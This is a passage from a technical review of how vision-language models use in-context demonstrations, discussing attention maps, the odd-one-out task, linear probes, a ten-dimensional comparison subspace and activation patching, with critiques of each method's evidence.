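The demonstration pictures mattered little to most models, which scored about the same when the researchers replaced the pictures with black images and kept the captions. Removing the pictures altogether badly hurt the base version of Idefics2 when there were few demonstrations, probably because its training data contained nothing like a prompt of captions alone. This may partly explain why Baldassini and colleagues gained 20 points in captioning by including the pictures, since doing so also restores the familiar format.

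Dos Santos and colleagues analyzed attention in five of the models. In four of them, the average weight on an image token was highest in the first layers, dropped sharply, then rose in the middle layers and again near the end. In InstructBLIP with the Vicuna language model, the weight started low and grew with depth, perhaps because the language model was frozen during training. They also measured the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_j w_j \log w_j$, which is high when a position spreads its attention over many tokens. Entropy was highest in the early layers.

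Adding demonstrations hardly changed the shape of either curve. The main exception was the base version of Idefics2, whose attention in the final layers was more diffuse with zero or one demonstration. However, the charts rescale all values to between 0 and 1, so they show in which layers attention to images peaks but not its absolute amount.

The researchers also added up the attention weights for each picture and each piece of text in 5-shot prompts. In every layer, Idefics2 and the LLaVA models gave the most weight to the opening text of the prompt, such as "USER:". Much of the rest went to the end of the prompt, which contains the query picture, the instruction and the words generated so far. The base version of Idefics2 spread attention over the demonstration captions in its middle and final layers. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave gave some weight to the text of the demonstrations and almost none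 to their pictures. From these weights and the tests with black images, dos Santos and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models relies mostly on text.

Part of a prompt can get a large attention weight without carrying any task information. The opening text gets the most weight, but it comes before all the demonstrations, so its hidden states don't depend on them and can't carry any task information.

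The maps also looked much the same when the demonstration images were black, so the attention weight on an image doesn't show that the model got any information from it. In its middle and final layers, InstructBLIP with Vicuna concentrated its attention on images, yet it scored higher on Flickr30K and NoCaps when the demonstration images were black. The black-image test is better evidence for the conclusion than the attention maps, but it covers only prompts that already state the task with "Describe this image" and include captions of similar images, which supply much of the answer.

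The two versions of Idefics2 suggest that instruction tuning makes a model rely less on demonstrations. The tuned version scored much higher than the base version without demonstrations, but about 20 points lower with many of them. After the first layer, the tuned version gave hardly any weight to the middle of the prompt, where most of the demonstrations are. The scores and the attention maps both support this interpretation, but they come from a single pair of models.

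A different way of combining the weights can give the opposite impression. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning* that attention concentrates on the first image in the prompt, and that little goes to the later ones, including the query. For each image token, they took the highest weight it received from any position and averaged this over heads. If those positions cover the whole prompt, this measure favors the first image, because more tokens come after it and any of them can supply the maximum. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so this may not be the only reason they disagree.

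### The odd-one-out task

Wang and Li used a task that the model has to infer. Each picture shows several objects, and one colour and one shape are in the minority. The right answer is either the odd colour or the odd shape, and only the labels of the demonstrations reveal which. There are ten possible colours and four possible shapes. In the text version, a sentence describes the objects. The researchers tested 500 queries of each kind. The scores, in percent, were as follows:

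| Model | Text, no demonstrations | Text, four | Pictures, no demonstrations | Pictures, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8 | 88.4 | 45.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0 | 80.5 | 43.6 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4 | 91.4 | 44.6 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0 | 89.7 | 48.0 | 78.8 |

A model that can find both odd features but doesn't know which one to name should be right half the time. The scores without demonstrations are mostly close to that level, so the models could evidently find an odd feature in a single picture. Four demonstrations helped in both the text and picture versions, but much more in text, except in the larger Qwen model. With pictures, the models more often named the wrong kind of feature, such as a shape when the demonstrations called for a colour, and more often gave the wrong value for the right kind of feature.

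Wang and Li measured the attention from each demonstration's label to its own picture. They divided the picture into the object that the label refers to, the object with the other odd feature, and everything else. In the middle layers, attention was much stronger to the correct object than to the rest of the picture, while in early and late layers it was diffuse. The peak in the middle layers appeared whether or not the model answered the query correctly.

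They then measured attention from the last token of the prompt to the labels and to the correct objects in the demonstrations. This attention was close to zero in the middle layers and rose sharply in the late ones, and it rose further when the model answered correctly.

Wang and Li conclude that the model forms a representation of the task within the demonstrations in its middle layers. They argue that this representation is no longer reliably present there by the time the answer position draws on the demonstrations, so the answer depends mainly on what the query picture shows.

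### Whether the task gets lost on the way

A model that used its demonstrations well could show the same timing, because a label has to take in information about its picture before later positions can get that information from the label. Each layer adds to a token's hidden state instead of replacing it, so what the label "gray" took from its picture in layer 15 may still be there in layer 30, even if the label no longer attends to the picture. Later layers might overwrite it, but attention weights can't show whether they do.

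The delay also occurred in prompts with correct answers, so it can't explain the errors by itself. Wang and Li don't report the same measurements for the text version, so their results don't show whether the delay is specific to pictures.

Information can also travel indirectly through the text of the question, as Salazar and colleagues found. In captioning experiments in *Instruction Anchor* (2026), blocking attention from the generated words to the image made almost no difference, and one caption score stayed at 20.0. Blocking attention from the instruction to the image lowered that score to 2.3. In the odd-one-out prompts, the words of the final question could similarly pick up the rule in the middle layers and pass it to the last token later. Measuring only the last token's attention to the demonstrations would miss this indirect route.

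Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Make LVLMs Focus*, found a different timing in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Idefics2-8B. They used prompts with three demonstrations, only one of which was relevant to the question, and measured how much that one contributed to the answer in each layer. They measured this with a saliency score, which accounts for both the size of an attention weight and its effect on the output. When the model answered correctly, the contribution rose from about layer 10 and stayed high until layer 20, but there was no such rise when it answered wrongly.

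Li and colleagues also compared the two models on 5,000 prompts that exactly one of them answered correctly. In layers 2 to 4, attention within the demonstrations matched the relevant parts of the pictures better when the answer was right, whereas Wang and Li found that the correct objects stood out whether or not the answer was right. The two studies differ in models, tasks and measures, so it's unclear which of these explains the conflict. But the results of Li and colleagues suggest that not all vision-language models use the demonstrations late.

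Wang and Li found the same pattern in 50 questions about more realistic images from the MM-Vet benchmark. In layers 11 to 23 of Gemma-3-12B, attention from the labels to the relevant regions was about 0.02 to 0.05, compared with 0.003 to 0.006 for other regions. They take this as evidence that the finding generalises. It also makes their interpretation less convincing, because an ordinary question about a picture states the task, so the pattern may have nothing to do with inferring a rule. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in several model families with no demonstrations in the prompt. The deeper layers gave extra weight to the part of the picture that contained the answer, even when the model answered wrongly.

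### Flattening and strengthening the weights

Wang and Li also tested their account by changing the attention. In one experiment, they made attention over the image tokens uniform, so that no part of a picture could receive more weight than another. The scores, in percent, were as follows:

| Model | No demonstrations | Four | Four, with uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2 | 69.1 | 45.4 |
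| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.6 | 78.5 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.6 | 72.9 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.0 | 78.6 | 0.0 |

They conclude that the demonstrations help only if the middle layers attend precisely to the pictures. If the intervention had only cancelled the benefit of the demonstrations, each model should have fallen back to about its score without them, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did. But Gemma-3-27B got nothing right. Naming colours and shapes at random would have produced some correct answers, so the intervention must have done more general damage.

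Part of the drop may come from flattening attention to the query picture. Wang and Li describe flattening attention over image tokens, without exempting the query picture or limiting the change to the middle layers. If the query picture was included, even a model that had inferred the rule perfectly would struggle to find the odd object. Flattening attention in prompts without demonstrations would show how much this contributes to the drop. A direct test of their claim would flatten only the labels' attention to their own pictures, and only in the middle layers.

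The comparison with zero-shot accuracy is also inexact, because the nearly equal scores of 45.4% and 45.2% probably come from different queries. With four demonstrations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 63.6% in the comparison of text and pictures but 69.1% here, and these two figures appear to come from different sets of prompts. The 63.6% comes from the 1,000 queries described above. The 69.1% matches the score in a later experiment, which used 290 queries in the format of TrueMICL and chose demonstrations for their similarity to the query. However, the zero-shot scores are the same in both tables.

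In their other experiment, Wang and Li try to repair the supposed fault. For each prompt, they find the layer in which the labels' attention to their pictures is most focused (has the lowest entropy). They then make the last token attend to the demonstration pictures in a similar way in later layers. The main text describes this as adding the labels' attention pattern to the last token's weights, but an appendix reports that this worked poorly. The version they used instead selects the image tokens that receive more than 1.5 times the average weight in the pattern, multiplies the last token's weights on those tokens by a constant (2 for the synthetic tasks), and rescales the result.

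The accuracy gains were small, at most 1.1 points across four models and three synthetic tasks. Six of the twelve comparisons improved by 0.34 points, which is one more correct answer out of 290, and two didn't change. On OK-VQA, the gains ranged from 0.04 to 1.1 points.

Changing the settings moved the scores by similar amounts. Wang and Li tuned the multiplier for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the odd-one-out task. A value of 1, which leaves the weights unchanged, gave 68.3%. The best values gave 69.0%, below the 69.1% in the main results for the unmodified model.

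Performance didn't fall in any of the comparisons, which is weak evidence that the extra attention helps with a few queries. The gain is far too small to show that a failure to pass on the task explains most of the gap between text and pictures, which was 24.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But it doesn't refute that explanation either. In the late layers of Gemma-3-12B, the last token's attention to the demonstrations' labels and relevant regions was only about 0.001 on the realistic images, so doubling it may barely change what reaches the answer position.

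### Weight, information and rules

Qiu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-R*, measured how much of the effect of demonstrations comes from direct attention to them. They ran a model on 64 questions from VQAv2, with and without eight demonstrations, and compared the output of each attention head at the tokens of the query. The difference divides exactly into four terms:

$$O_{\text{with}} - O_{\text{without}} = \Delta A\,V + A\,\Delta V + \Delta A\,\Delta V + A_D V_D$$

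$A$ holds the attention weights among the query's tokens when there are no demonstrations, and $V$ holds the $v$ vectors of those tokens. $\Delta A$ and $\Delta V$ are the changes that the demonstrations cause. The last term is what the query's tokens receive directly from the demonstrations. On average, it made up 25.1% of the combined size of the four terms. Changed weights within the query made up 29.2%, changed $v$ vectors 25.7%, and the interaction between the two 20.0%. The terms partly cancel, so these percentages are not shares of the total effect.

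A map of attention from the query to the demonstrations shows only the weights in the last term, $A_D$. It misses changes in the query's own $v$ vectors, which contain information that earlier layers have already moved there from the demonstrations. Qiu and colleagues also found that the query's tokens gave 30% of their attention to the demonstrations on average, and more than half in the first layer. Wang and Li found near-zero values in the middle layers, but the two results are compatible because Wang and Li's values cover only the last token's attention to the labels and the correct objects.

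Two 2019 studies, summarised in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), had already raised similar doubts about text models. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily weighted tokens often had little effect, while removing lightly weighted ones sometimes ruined the output.

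Attention to an image affects a model's answer but is a poor guide to whether that answer is correct. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on prompts without demonstrations. Masking the 30% of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points in PaliGemma. Yet over 3,090 examples, the number of separate regions a model focused on had a correlation of 0.001 with whether its answer was correct. A probe on the hidden states predicted correctness much better than any measure of attention did.

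The tokens that cover an object may also lack the information that matters. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which the model had to use the left-to-right order of coloured squares in a picture. Replacing the squares' tokens with those from another picture did not reliably change the answer, but replacing the tokens of the surrounding background as well did. *Where To Look?* (2026) similarly found that the image tokens with the strongest effect on the answer often lay away from the object in question. In the odd-one-out task, an object is odd only in comparison with the others in the picture, so a label's attention to that object doesn't show that the model has registered it as odd.

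It also does not show that the model has inferred the rule. If a demonstration has the label "gray" and one object in its picture is gray, the label may attend to that object only because the word matches the colour. A model could link all four labels to the right objects this way without comparing the demonstrations, recognising that colour matters, or representing the rule "name the odd colour" anywhere. Labels that name the majority colour could be used to check this. If these labels attended to the majority objects just as strongly, the peak in the middle layers would reflect word matching.

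A model that guesses between colour and shape will often be right, so separating correct from incorrect answers doesn't solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B one demonstration on a set of visual logic puzzles, it answered 25.2% of the puzzles correctly but worked out the correct rule in only 2.7% of all the puzzles. A better test for the odd-one-out task would show the model the same four pictures twice, once with colour labels and once with shape labels, and compare the hidden states that follow.

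## Reading the task out of hidden states with probes

Researchers also examine hidden states directly, because attention weights don't show what those states contain. The states at the answer position may differ between colour and flavour demonstrations because of the task, or only because of something that accompanies it, such as the label words.

### Three ways to read a hidden state

A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the numbers in a state. Suppose researchers collect the state $h$ at the answer position, after one particular layer, from a few hundred colour prompts and a few hundred flavour prompts. They then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

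$$p(\text{colour} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

comes close to 1 for the colour prompts and close to 0 for the flavour prompts. Only accuracy on prompts left out of the fitting counts. When each state has several thousand numbers, a linear probe can usually separate a few hundred states perfectly even if the labels are random.

A nearest-centroid classifier averages the states of each class to get a centroid, then assigns a new state to the class with the most similar centroid, without fitting any weights. For example, suppose each state has two numbers. Two colour prompts give (4, 1) and (2, 1), and two flavour prompts give (1, 2) and (1, 4), so the centroids are (3, 1) and (1, 3). For a new state (3, 2), the dot product is 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11 with the colour centroid and 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9 with the flavour centroid, so the classifier chooses colour. In this example, it checks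 whether the first number is larger than the second, as a linear probe with $w = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$ would.

Irrelevant variation can easily dominate this method's results. If each state had a third number that ranged from −50 to 50 for unrelated reasons, the dot products would depend almost entirely on that number. A linear probe could ignore that number by giving it a weight of zero.

The third method, the logit lens, converts a state into words. It takes the matrix $W_U$ that normally turns the final hidden state into vocabulary scores and applies it, after the model's usual final normalisation, to the state from an earlier layer:

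$$s^{\,l} = W_U \, \text{norm}(h^{\,l})$$

In the lemon prompt, the top word might be "color" in a middle layer and "green" near the end. Luo and colleagues found words naming the task in middle layers. The lens needs no training and no list of candidate tasks. But many tasks have no one-word name, and middle layers may store information in directions that don't affect the word scores the output matrix produces. A variant called the tuned lens partly corrects the second problem with a small trained map for each layer.

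Hidden states may contain information that probes and other decoding methods fail to find. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment by Nadaf on text models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, a function vector steered the output, yet neither kind of lens could recover the answer from the hidden states, and nor could a probe with two layers.

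A successful readout can be just as misleading. Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025), in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, gave models six pictures that fit a rule, six that didn't, and a query picture to sort into one of the two groups. They also applied a nearest-centroid classifier to the output of each model's image encoder. For Phi-3.5-Vision, the classifier sorted 84.0% of the queries correctly, while the model itself sorted only 59.0% correctly. The classifier used the group label of every example to do the inference itself, so its success shows only that the pictures were easy to sort. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, in contrast, answered 93.6% correctly, while the same kind of classifier scored 74.8% on the model's final-layer image states.

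### Probes under a changing question

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, used probes to study how an instruction changes the state at the last token. They showed LLaVA-1.5 pictures of dogs with the question "Does this image show an animal?" and an instruction to answer yes or no. At each of the model's 32 layers, they trained a linear probe to identify the dog's breed from the last token's state. The question and answer were the same for every breed, so the probe had to rely on information about the picture.

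Yu and Lee then kept the probes fixed and tested them on new pictures with altered questions. Some changes were only to the wording, such as "picture" for "image" or "feature" for "show". In another version, "plane" replaced "animal", which made the right answer no. They call this negation, though the question contains no "not". In a third version, the question stayed the same but the model had to answer with 1 or 0. They used only pictures for which the model gave the expected answer to both the original and the altered version.

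From the changes in probe accuracy, they inferred four stages:

| Layers of LLaVA-1.5 | What happened to the breed probe | Inferred stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Altered questions made little difference | Taking in the picture |
| 5–11 | Even small changes in wording lowered accuracy | Combining the picture with the wording |
| 12–15 | Accuracy rose again when only the answer format differed | Working out the answer |
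| 16–32 | Accuracy fell when the answer format differed | Preparing the output |

The boundaries are approximate. At layer 13, replacing "show" with "feature" still lowered accuracy by about 40%, although this layer belongs to the third stage. In later layers, accuracy was almost as high with the reworded questions as with the original, but it stayed low with the question about a plane. LLaVA-NeXT, built on Llama 3, showed much the same pattern. In Qwen2-VL, wording began to matter at layer 2, and the stage of working out the answer ran from about layer 10 to layer 20 of 28.

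Accuracy could fall even if the model still represents the breeds just as distinctly. A new question may shift all the states in the same direction, and a probe fitted to the old states would then misclassify the new ones. Training a fresh probe for each question would show whether this had happened. The experiment therefore shows only that the last token's state depends on the wording, the expected answer and the answer format, and that this dependence varies with depth, which is less than the names of the stages imply. Yu and Lee also set the task by instruction rather than demonstrations, so their results don't show where a model would represent a task it had to infer.

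Two 2026 studies also found that instructions reshape these states. *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes linear classifiers trained on the last-token state of Qwen2-VL, with four pictures per class. The model received one picture at a time, followed by a question. On a dataset of aircraft, accuracy was 40.9% with a general question about the object in the image and 60.7% with a domain-specific question. The average over 12 datasets rose from 75.6% to 79.9%, though the more specific question lowered accuracy slightly on satellite images and traffic signs. In tasks with ten classes, about a quarter of the model's 784 attention heads separated the classes better than its final state did, a handful of them by more than ten points.

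The best head also varied with the question. The researchers joined pictures of birds and aircraft side by side and, for each question, selected the head that best separated the classes. The selected head attended to whichever object the question was about. Because this selection used labelled pictures, the heads are good places to read out a bird's species or a plane's type, but they don't necessarily represent whether the model should name the bird or the plane.

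*TaskVICL* uses Qwen3-VL-4B's own hidden states to select demonstrations from a large collection. The questions about a photograph's object and about its setting shared only 12.08% of the selected examples. For the object question, 92.5% of the examples showed the same object as the query, and for the setting question, 59.0% showed the same setting. Some of this difference is trivial, because the collection contained both questions, and hidden states that follow the same words tend to be alike.

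A test on bird species is more informative because every example had the same question. Accuracy was 81.5% when the researchers retrieved demonstrations using hidden states computed with the task text. When they computed the states with "Describe the image briefly" instead, accuracy fell to 46.3%, and adding the list of species raised it to 69.2%. States from the first 12 layers gave 32.1%, the middle 12 gave 78.1%, and the last 12 gave 81.0%. The text thus affects which features of a bird are prominent in the state, mostly beyond the early layers. But the researchers computed all these states before adding any demonstrations.

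Task text that comes before a picture can also change the picture's hidden states. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), linear probes used the image tokens covering one object to predict whether the text referred to that object. Accuracy started near chance (50%) and peaked in the middle to late layers. Without the task text, it stayed at chance in every layer. Demonstrations also come before the query picture, so they could change its image tokens similarly. A search for the inferred task should therefore include those tokens as well as the answer position.

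### Ten dimensions for comparing examples

*Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed readout from prompts with demonstrations. Its main model was Ministral 3 (3B), which has 26 layers and hidden states of 3,072 numbers. Each prompt contained three labelled pictures from each of three classes, followed by a query picture from one of those classes. The classes came from ten datasets, including ones of aircraft, textures, satellite images, flowers and food.

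The labels were the meaningless words "Rud", "Baz" and "Gip", so the model couldn't name a class from memory. The choice of nonsense words also mattered. With the more usual "Foo" and "Bar", once one word had appeared, a larger Ministral model gave a 48.9% probability to the other as the next label, presumably because the two often appeared together in its training data. With "Rud" and "Baz", that probability was 0.0%.

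In every example, the text "label:" stood between the picture and its label word. The model predicts the label word at the colon, where the hidden state can't yet contain that word. The researchers computed a centroid for each of the three classes from the states at the nine demonstrations' colons, then compared the state at the query's colon with each centroid. Accuracy was close to chance (33%). When they used the average state of each picture's image tokens instead, accuracy in most layers was comparable to the model's own 82.4%.

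They suspected that the colon contained the relevant information in only a few directions, which the rest of the state swamped. For each layer they trained a matrix $\Phi$ that reduces a state $h$ from 3,072 numbers to 128, written $z = \Phi h$. The model itself stayed frozen. Over about 32,000 prompts, training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \left( z_{\text{query}} \cdot \mu_k - t_k \right)^2$$

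where $\mu_k$ is the centroid of class $k$ after the reduction, and $t_k$ is 1 for the query's class and 0 for the other two. This training rewards a projection in which pictures of the same class lie close together, whatever the classes are.

After projection, the nearest-centroid classifier improved from layer 6 onward and reached about 90% at layer 16, higher than the model's own accuracy. Most of the 128 available dimensions contributed little. The researchers measured the effective number of dimensions with the participation ratio,

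$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the projection along its $i$-th direction. Ten equally strong directions give a value of 10, while one dominant direction gives a value near 1. At layer 16 the result was 10.2. Four other models with 4 to 9 billion parameters gave values between 7.5 and 10.3, with accuracy peaking between layers 17 and 23.

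The figure of ten dimensions depends on the training data. Training the equivalent projection for image tokens on prompts with 17 pictures instead of 10 gave about 11 dimensions, and training it only on aircraft gave 6.6. A projection trained on textures worked increasingly well on aircraft between layers 7 and 15, which suggests that different domains come to share directions. It still did worse on aircraft than a projection trained on aircraft, so part of what the training found was specific to each domain.

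To test whether the model uses these directions, de Senneville and colleagues removed the 15 strongest from every token's state at layer 16. In other runs, they doubled the state's component along those directions or removed 128 random dimensions. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent and the change in percentage points.

| Examples per class | Unmodified accuracy | 15 directions removed | 128 random dimensions removed | 15 directions doubled |
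|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4 | −7.1 | −0.4 | +7.5 |
| 2 | 77.2 | −10.8 | −1.2 | +4.7 |
| 3 | 82.4 | −12.9 | −1.9 | +3.9 |
| 4 | 84.2 | −12.0 | −2.5 | +3.0 |
| 5 | 85.4 | −10.6 | −2.2 | +2.9 |

Random dimensions are a fairly weak control, because hidden states often vary far more along some directions than others. Removing 15 directions with a lot of variation might do damage whatever they represent. The doubling is more persuasive, since general damage wouldn't raise accuracy.

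With three examples per class, the model still reached 69.5% accuracy after the subspace's 15 directions were removed. That is about twice the chance rate, although De Senneville and colleagues describe the subspace as necessary for classifying images from demonstrations. Removing the directions only at the colons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The researchers suggest that later layers may copy the information back from other text tokens. It could also come from the image tokens, which represent the same comparisons along mostly different directions.

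#### How the subspace forms

The image tokens undergo a similar compression first. The effective number of dimensions needed to separate their classes fell from 32 at the input to about 10 at layer 15. The information then appears to move from the images to the text between layers 15 and 16. Removing the image tokens' discriminative directions at layer 15 lowered performance by 6.4 points, and blocking attention from the text to the images at the next step lowered it by 5.2. Three heads in layer 16 attended especially strongly to the query image, often to a few tokens at fixed positions rather than to the object.

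The researchers also offer a theory of how such a compression could come about. A nearest-centroid classifier needs only the dot products between pictures. For $N$ examples of class $k$, the score is

$$x_{\text{query}} \cdot \mu_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in k} x_{\text{query}} \cdot x_i$$

so a much shorter description of the pictures works equally well if it preserves those products. Let the columns of $X$ be the original picture vectors and the columns of $Z_l$ their compressed versions at layer $l$. In a simplified transformer, one attention layer can carry out the update

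$$Z_{l+1} = Z_l + \eta\, Z_l \left( X^\top X - Z_l^\top Z_l \right)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The bracket is the gap between the original dot products and the compressed ones, and the update stops when the gap is zero. De Senneville and colleagues proved that it converges under suitable starting conditions. The simplified model lets each picture attend to later ones and leaves out the softmax that normalises attention weights, so the proof doesn't cover a real vision-language model.

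Some evidence suggests that Ministral 3 does something similar. The researchers picked the 2% of heads whose weights best preserved the discriminative directions from one layer to the next, and blocked those heads' attention from each picture to the others. The image tokens then no longer gained accuracy in the ten strongest dimensions. Blocking the same number of random heads did not have this effect. This supports the idea that comparisons between pictures help to compress them, though the actual computation may be more complicated than the update above.

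#### Why the subspace is not the task

This subspace represents which pictures resemble each other. Shuffling the labels among the demonstrations had almost no effect on how it formed or on its peak accuracy, so the information about which class is "Rud" and which is "Baz" must lie elsewhere or enter later. After layer 16, the readout was more accurate when the labels were correct. The number of induction heads also rose sharply just after layer 16, which fits a process in which the model first finds similar pictures and then copies their labels.

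The subspace was also largely the same for textures and aircraft, so a later layer can't use it to identify which kind of thing to classify. In the lemon prompts, a subspace like this would place the pictured leek near other vegetables, but it wouldn't determine whether the answer should be "green" or "oniony".

Tests on other tasks support this conclusion. De Senneville and colleagues ran seven benchmarks with two demonstrations per class or task, and removed all 128 dimensions of the projection. Accuracy fell by 4 to 17 points on the three classification benchmarks. The other four benchmarks test whether a model can tell if two inputs match, such as a caption and a picture. Accuracy rose by 3 to 6.5 points on three of these and fell by 2 points on the fourth. In the matching tasks, the demonstrations show what to do, but the answer depends only on the query. If the removed dimensions had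 contained the task, accuracy should have fallen on these benchmarks too. Each benchmark had only 200 prompts, so the smaller changes could be noise.

The study therefore locates a step the model uses when it compares a query with its demonstrations. For tasks like Rostami's arbitrary labels, this step may be much of what the model needs to answer. A task such as "name the colour" needs more, because the right answer may not appear among the demonstrations.

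### Perfect accuracy for the wrong reason

A probe can predict a task's label perfectly without detecting anything about how the model does the task. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) showed how easily this happens in a text model, Qwen3-14B. The study used 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one for deduction, one for induction and one for abduction (finding the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

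The types also differed in the number of answer options, with two for the abduction problems and four for the others. Each type came from its own dataset, so a probe trained to identify the dataset also scored 100%, and it was impossible to tell from the scores whether a probe had detected the type or the dataset. Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to predict each hidden state from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. The probe scored about 33.5% on what remained, where chance was 33.3%.

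The subtraction can't establish Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that format explains the entire separation. Each type of reasoning has its own dataset in this design, so removing everything that predicts the dataset would also remove a real representation of reasoning. They acknowledge that their method may remove genuine signal, and leave a version that removes only option count and response length to future work. Accuracy remained nearly perfect when they restricted the test to the two benchmarks with four options, so option count wasn't the only difference. Vocabulary, subject matter or a real difference in reasoning could explain the rest.

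Even with this flaw, the study undermines the original inference that perfect accuracy shows distinct kinds of reasoning. The same problem would affect a simple probe that separates colour prompts from flavour prompts. Even at the answer position, the probe could succeed by detecting recent colour words, and in late layers it could also detect that the next word will be a colour. Yu and Lee's results support this concern about late layers, because the late states in their models depended heavily on the form of the expected answer.

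### A probe for the demonstrated task

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a probe trained to identify the demonstrated task inside a vision-language model. The existing probes identify breeds, objects or classes of pictures, or compare hidden states after different written instructions.

In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) used a nearest-neighbour classifier to identify the task from the middle-layer states of text models. The classifier labels a state according to the most similar labelled states. They tested Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. In one set of tasks, the model had to find the first noun, verb or other part of speech in a sentence. In another, it had to infer which of six logical operations turned two five-digit binary numbers into a third. They kept the inputs similar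 across tasks so that the inputs alone wouldn't reveal the task. The better the classifier could identify the task, the better the model tended to perform it.

Even when tasks have similar inputs, their labels can reveal which task is being demonstrated. With random binary inputs, AND produces a 1 a quarter of the time, XOR half the time and OR three-quarters of the time, so a classifier could distinguish these three operations just by counting the ones in the labels. XOR and XNOR both produce a 1 half the time, so distinguishing those two would be stronger evidence that the hidden states encode the operation.

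With a vision-language model, researchers can use pictures to remove the difference in wording. Suppose each picture shows two fruits side by side, and the label names either the one on the left or the one on the right. Mirroring every demonstration picture while keeping the labels turns one task into the other. Salazar and colleagues similarly used mirroring to change the correct answer to questions about position. If researchers also mirror half of the original pictures at random before building the prompts, the task can be identified only from the relation between each picture and its label.

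The query picture can stay the same in both versions, with each fruit appearing equally often on either side across the test set. The final answer will still depend on the task, so a probe at the answer position might detect the answer instead of the task. Researchers could reduce this problem by also probing the words that introduce the query picture. The model hasn't received the picture at that point, so a probe that works there can't be reading the answer. It might still detect only how the last demonstration's label related to its picture, so some prompts should mix the two rules. If the probe's output always matched the last demonstration's rule in these prompts, the probe would be tracking a single example and not a task inferred from all of them.

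Mirrored versions of a prompt should go together in either the training set or the test set. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) does this with 355 pairs of construction images, so a probe can't succeed by recognising a scene from training. A stricter test would use fruits that never appeared in the probe's training prompts. Researchers should also train the same probe with shuffled task labels, as in *Response Wide Shut?* (2025). If this probe still does well on test prompts, information is leaking between the two sets or the probe is learning from an accidental pattern.

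The probe's accuracy should also be compared with that of a classifier that receives only the image encoder's output and the label words. If that classifier identifies the task equally well, the probe's success is weak evidence that the language model computed the task. A linear classifier would probably do poorly on these inputs, because the task depends on a relation between picture and word. A larger one could learn that relation by itself, which is a good reason to keep the probe simple.

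The model also has to be able to do the task, and its mistakes would be a useful test. If the demonstrations call for the fruit on the right but the model names the one on the left, a probe that reads the task the model is following should indicate "left", while a probe that reads the prompt's actual rule would indicate "right". Scoring the probe only against the intended task would hide this difference.

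Even a probe that passed all these tests would not show whether the model uses the information. To test this, researchers could push the state along the probe's direction and see whether the model names the other fruit, but they would need to compare the result with pushes of the same size in random directions. Sahoo and colleagues ran such a comparison on up to 15 problems that their model had answered wrongly. Moving the states toward a different type of reasoning corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions, and 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one.

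## Copying hidden states from one prompt into another

Activation patching is a harder test than a probe because the model itself has to use the hidden state. It involves no trained classifier, so a success can't come from a classifier doing the inference.

### The procedure in text models

Most later work follows the version that Hendel, Geva and Globerson developed in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They proposed that in-context learning has two steps. Up to some layer $L$, the model turns the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta$. In the remaining layers, it applies that vector to the query $x$. If $T$ is the whole model, then

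$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ computes the vector and $f$ applies it. An ordinary run doesn't keep the two apart, because every layer can attend to both the demonstrations and the query. The vector could contain information about the query, and the later layers could go back to the demonstrations. The procedure prevents both:

1. Run the model on the demonstrations and an unrelated dummy query, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
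2. Save the hidden state of the last arrow after layer $L$.
3. Run the model on the real query alone, "Corn →", and replace the arrow's state after layer $L$ with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish. If the state carried the task, the model answers "Yellow".

The last arrow is the answer position. To choose $L$, the researchers tried each layer on a separate set of examples. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. A peak in the middle makes sense because an early state doesn't yet encode the task, and a late one may already contain the answer for the plum.

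Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks with one-token answers, including translation, plurals and capital cities, on seven models. Patching kept about 80% to 90% of the models' accuracy with demonstrations, compared with 10% to 20% for the query alone.

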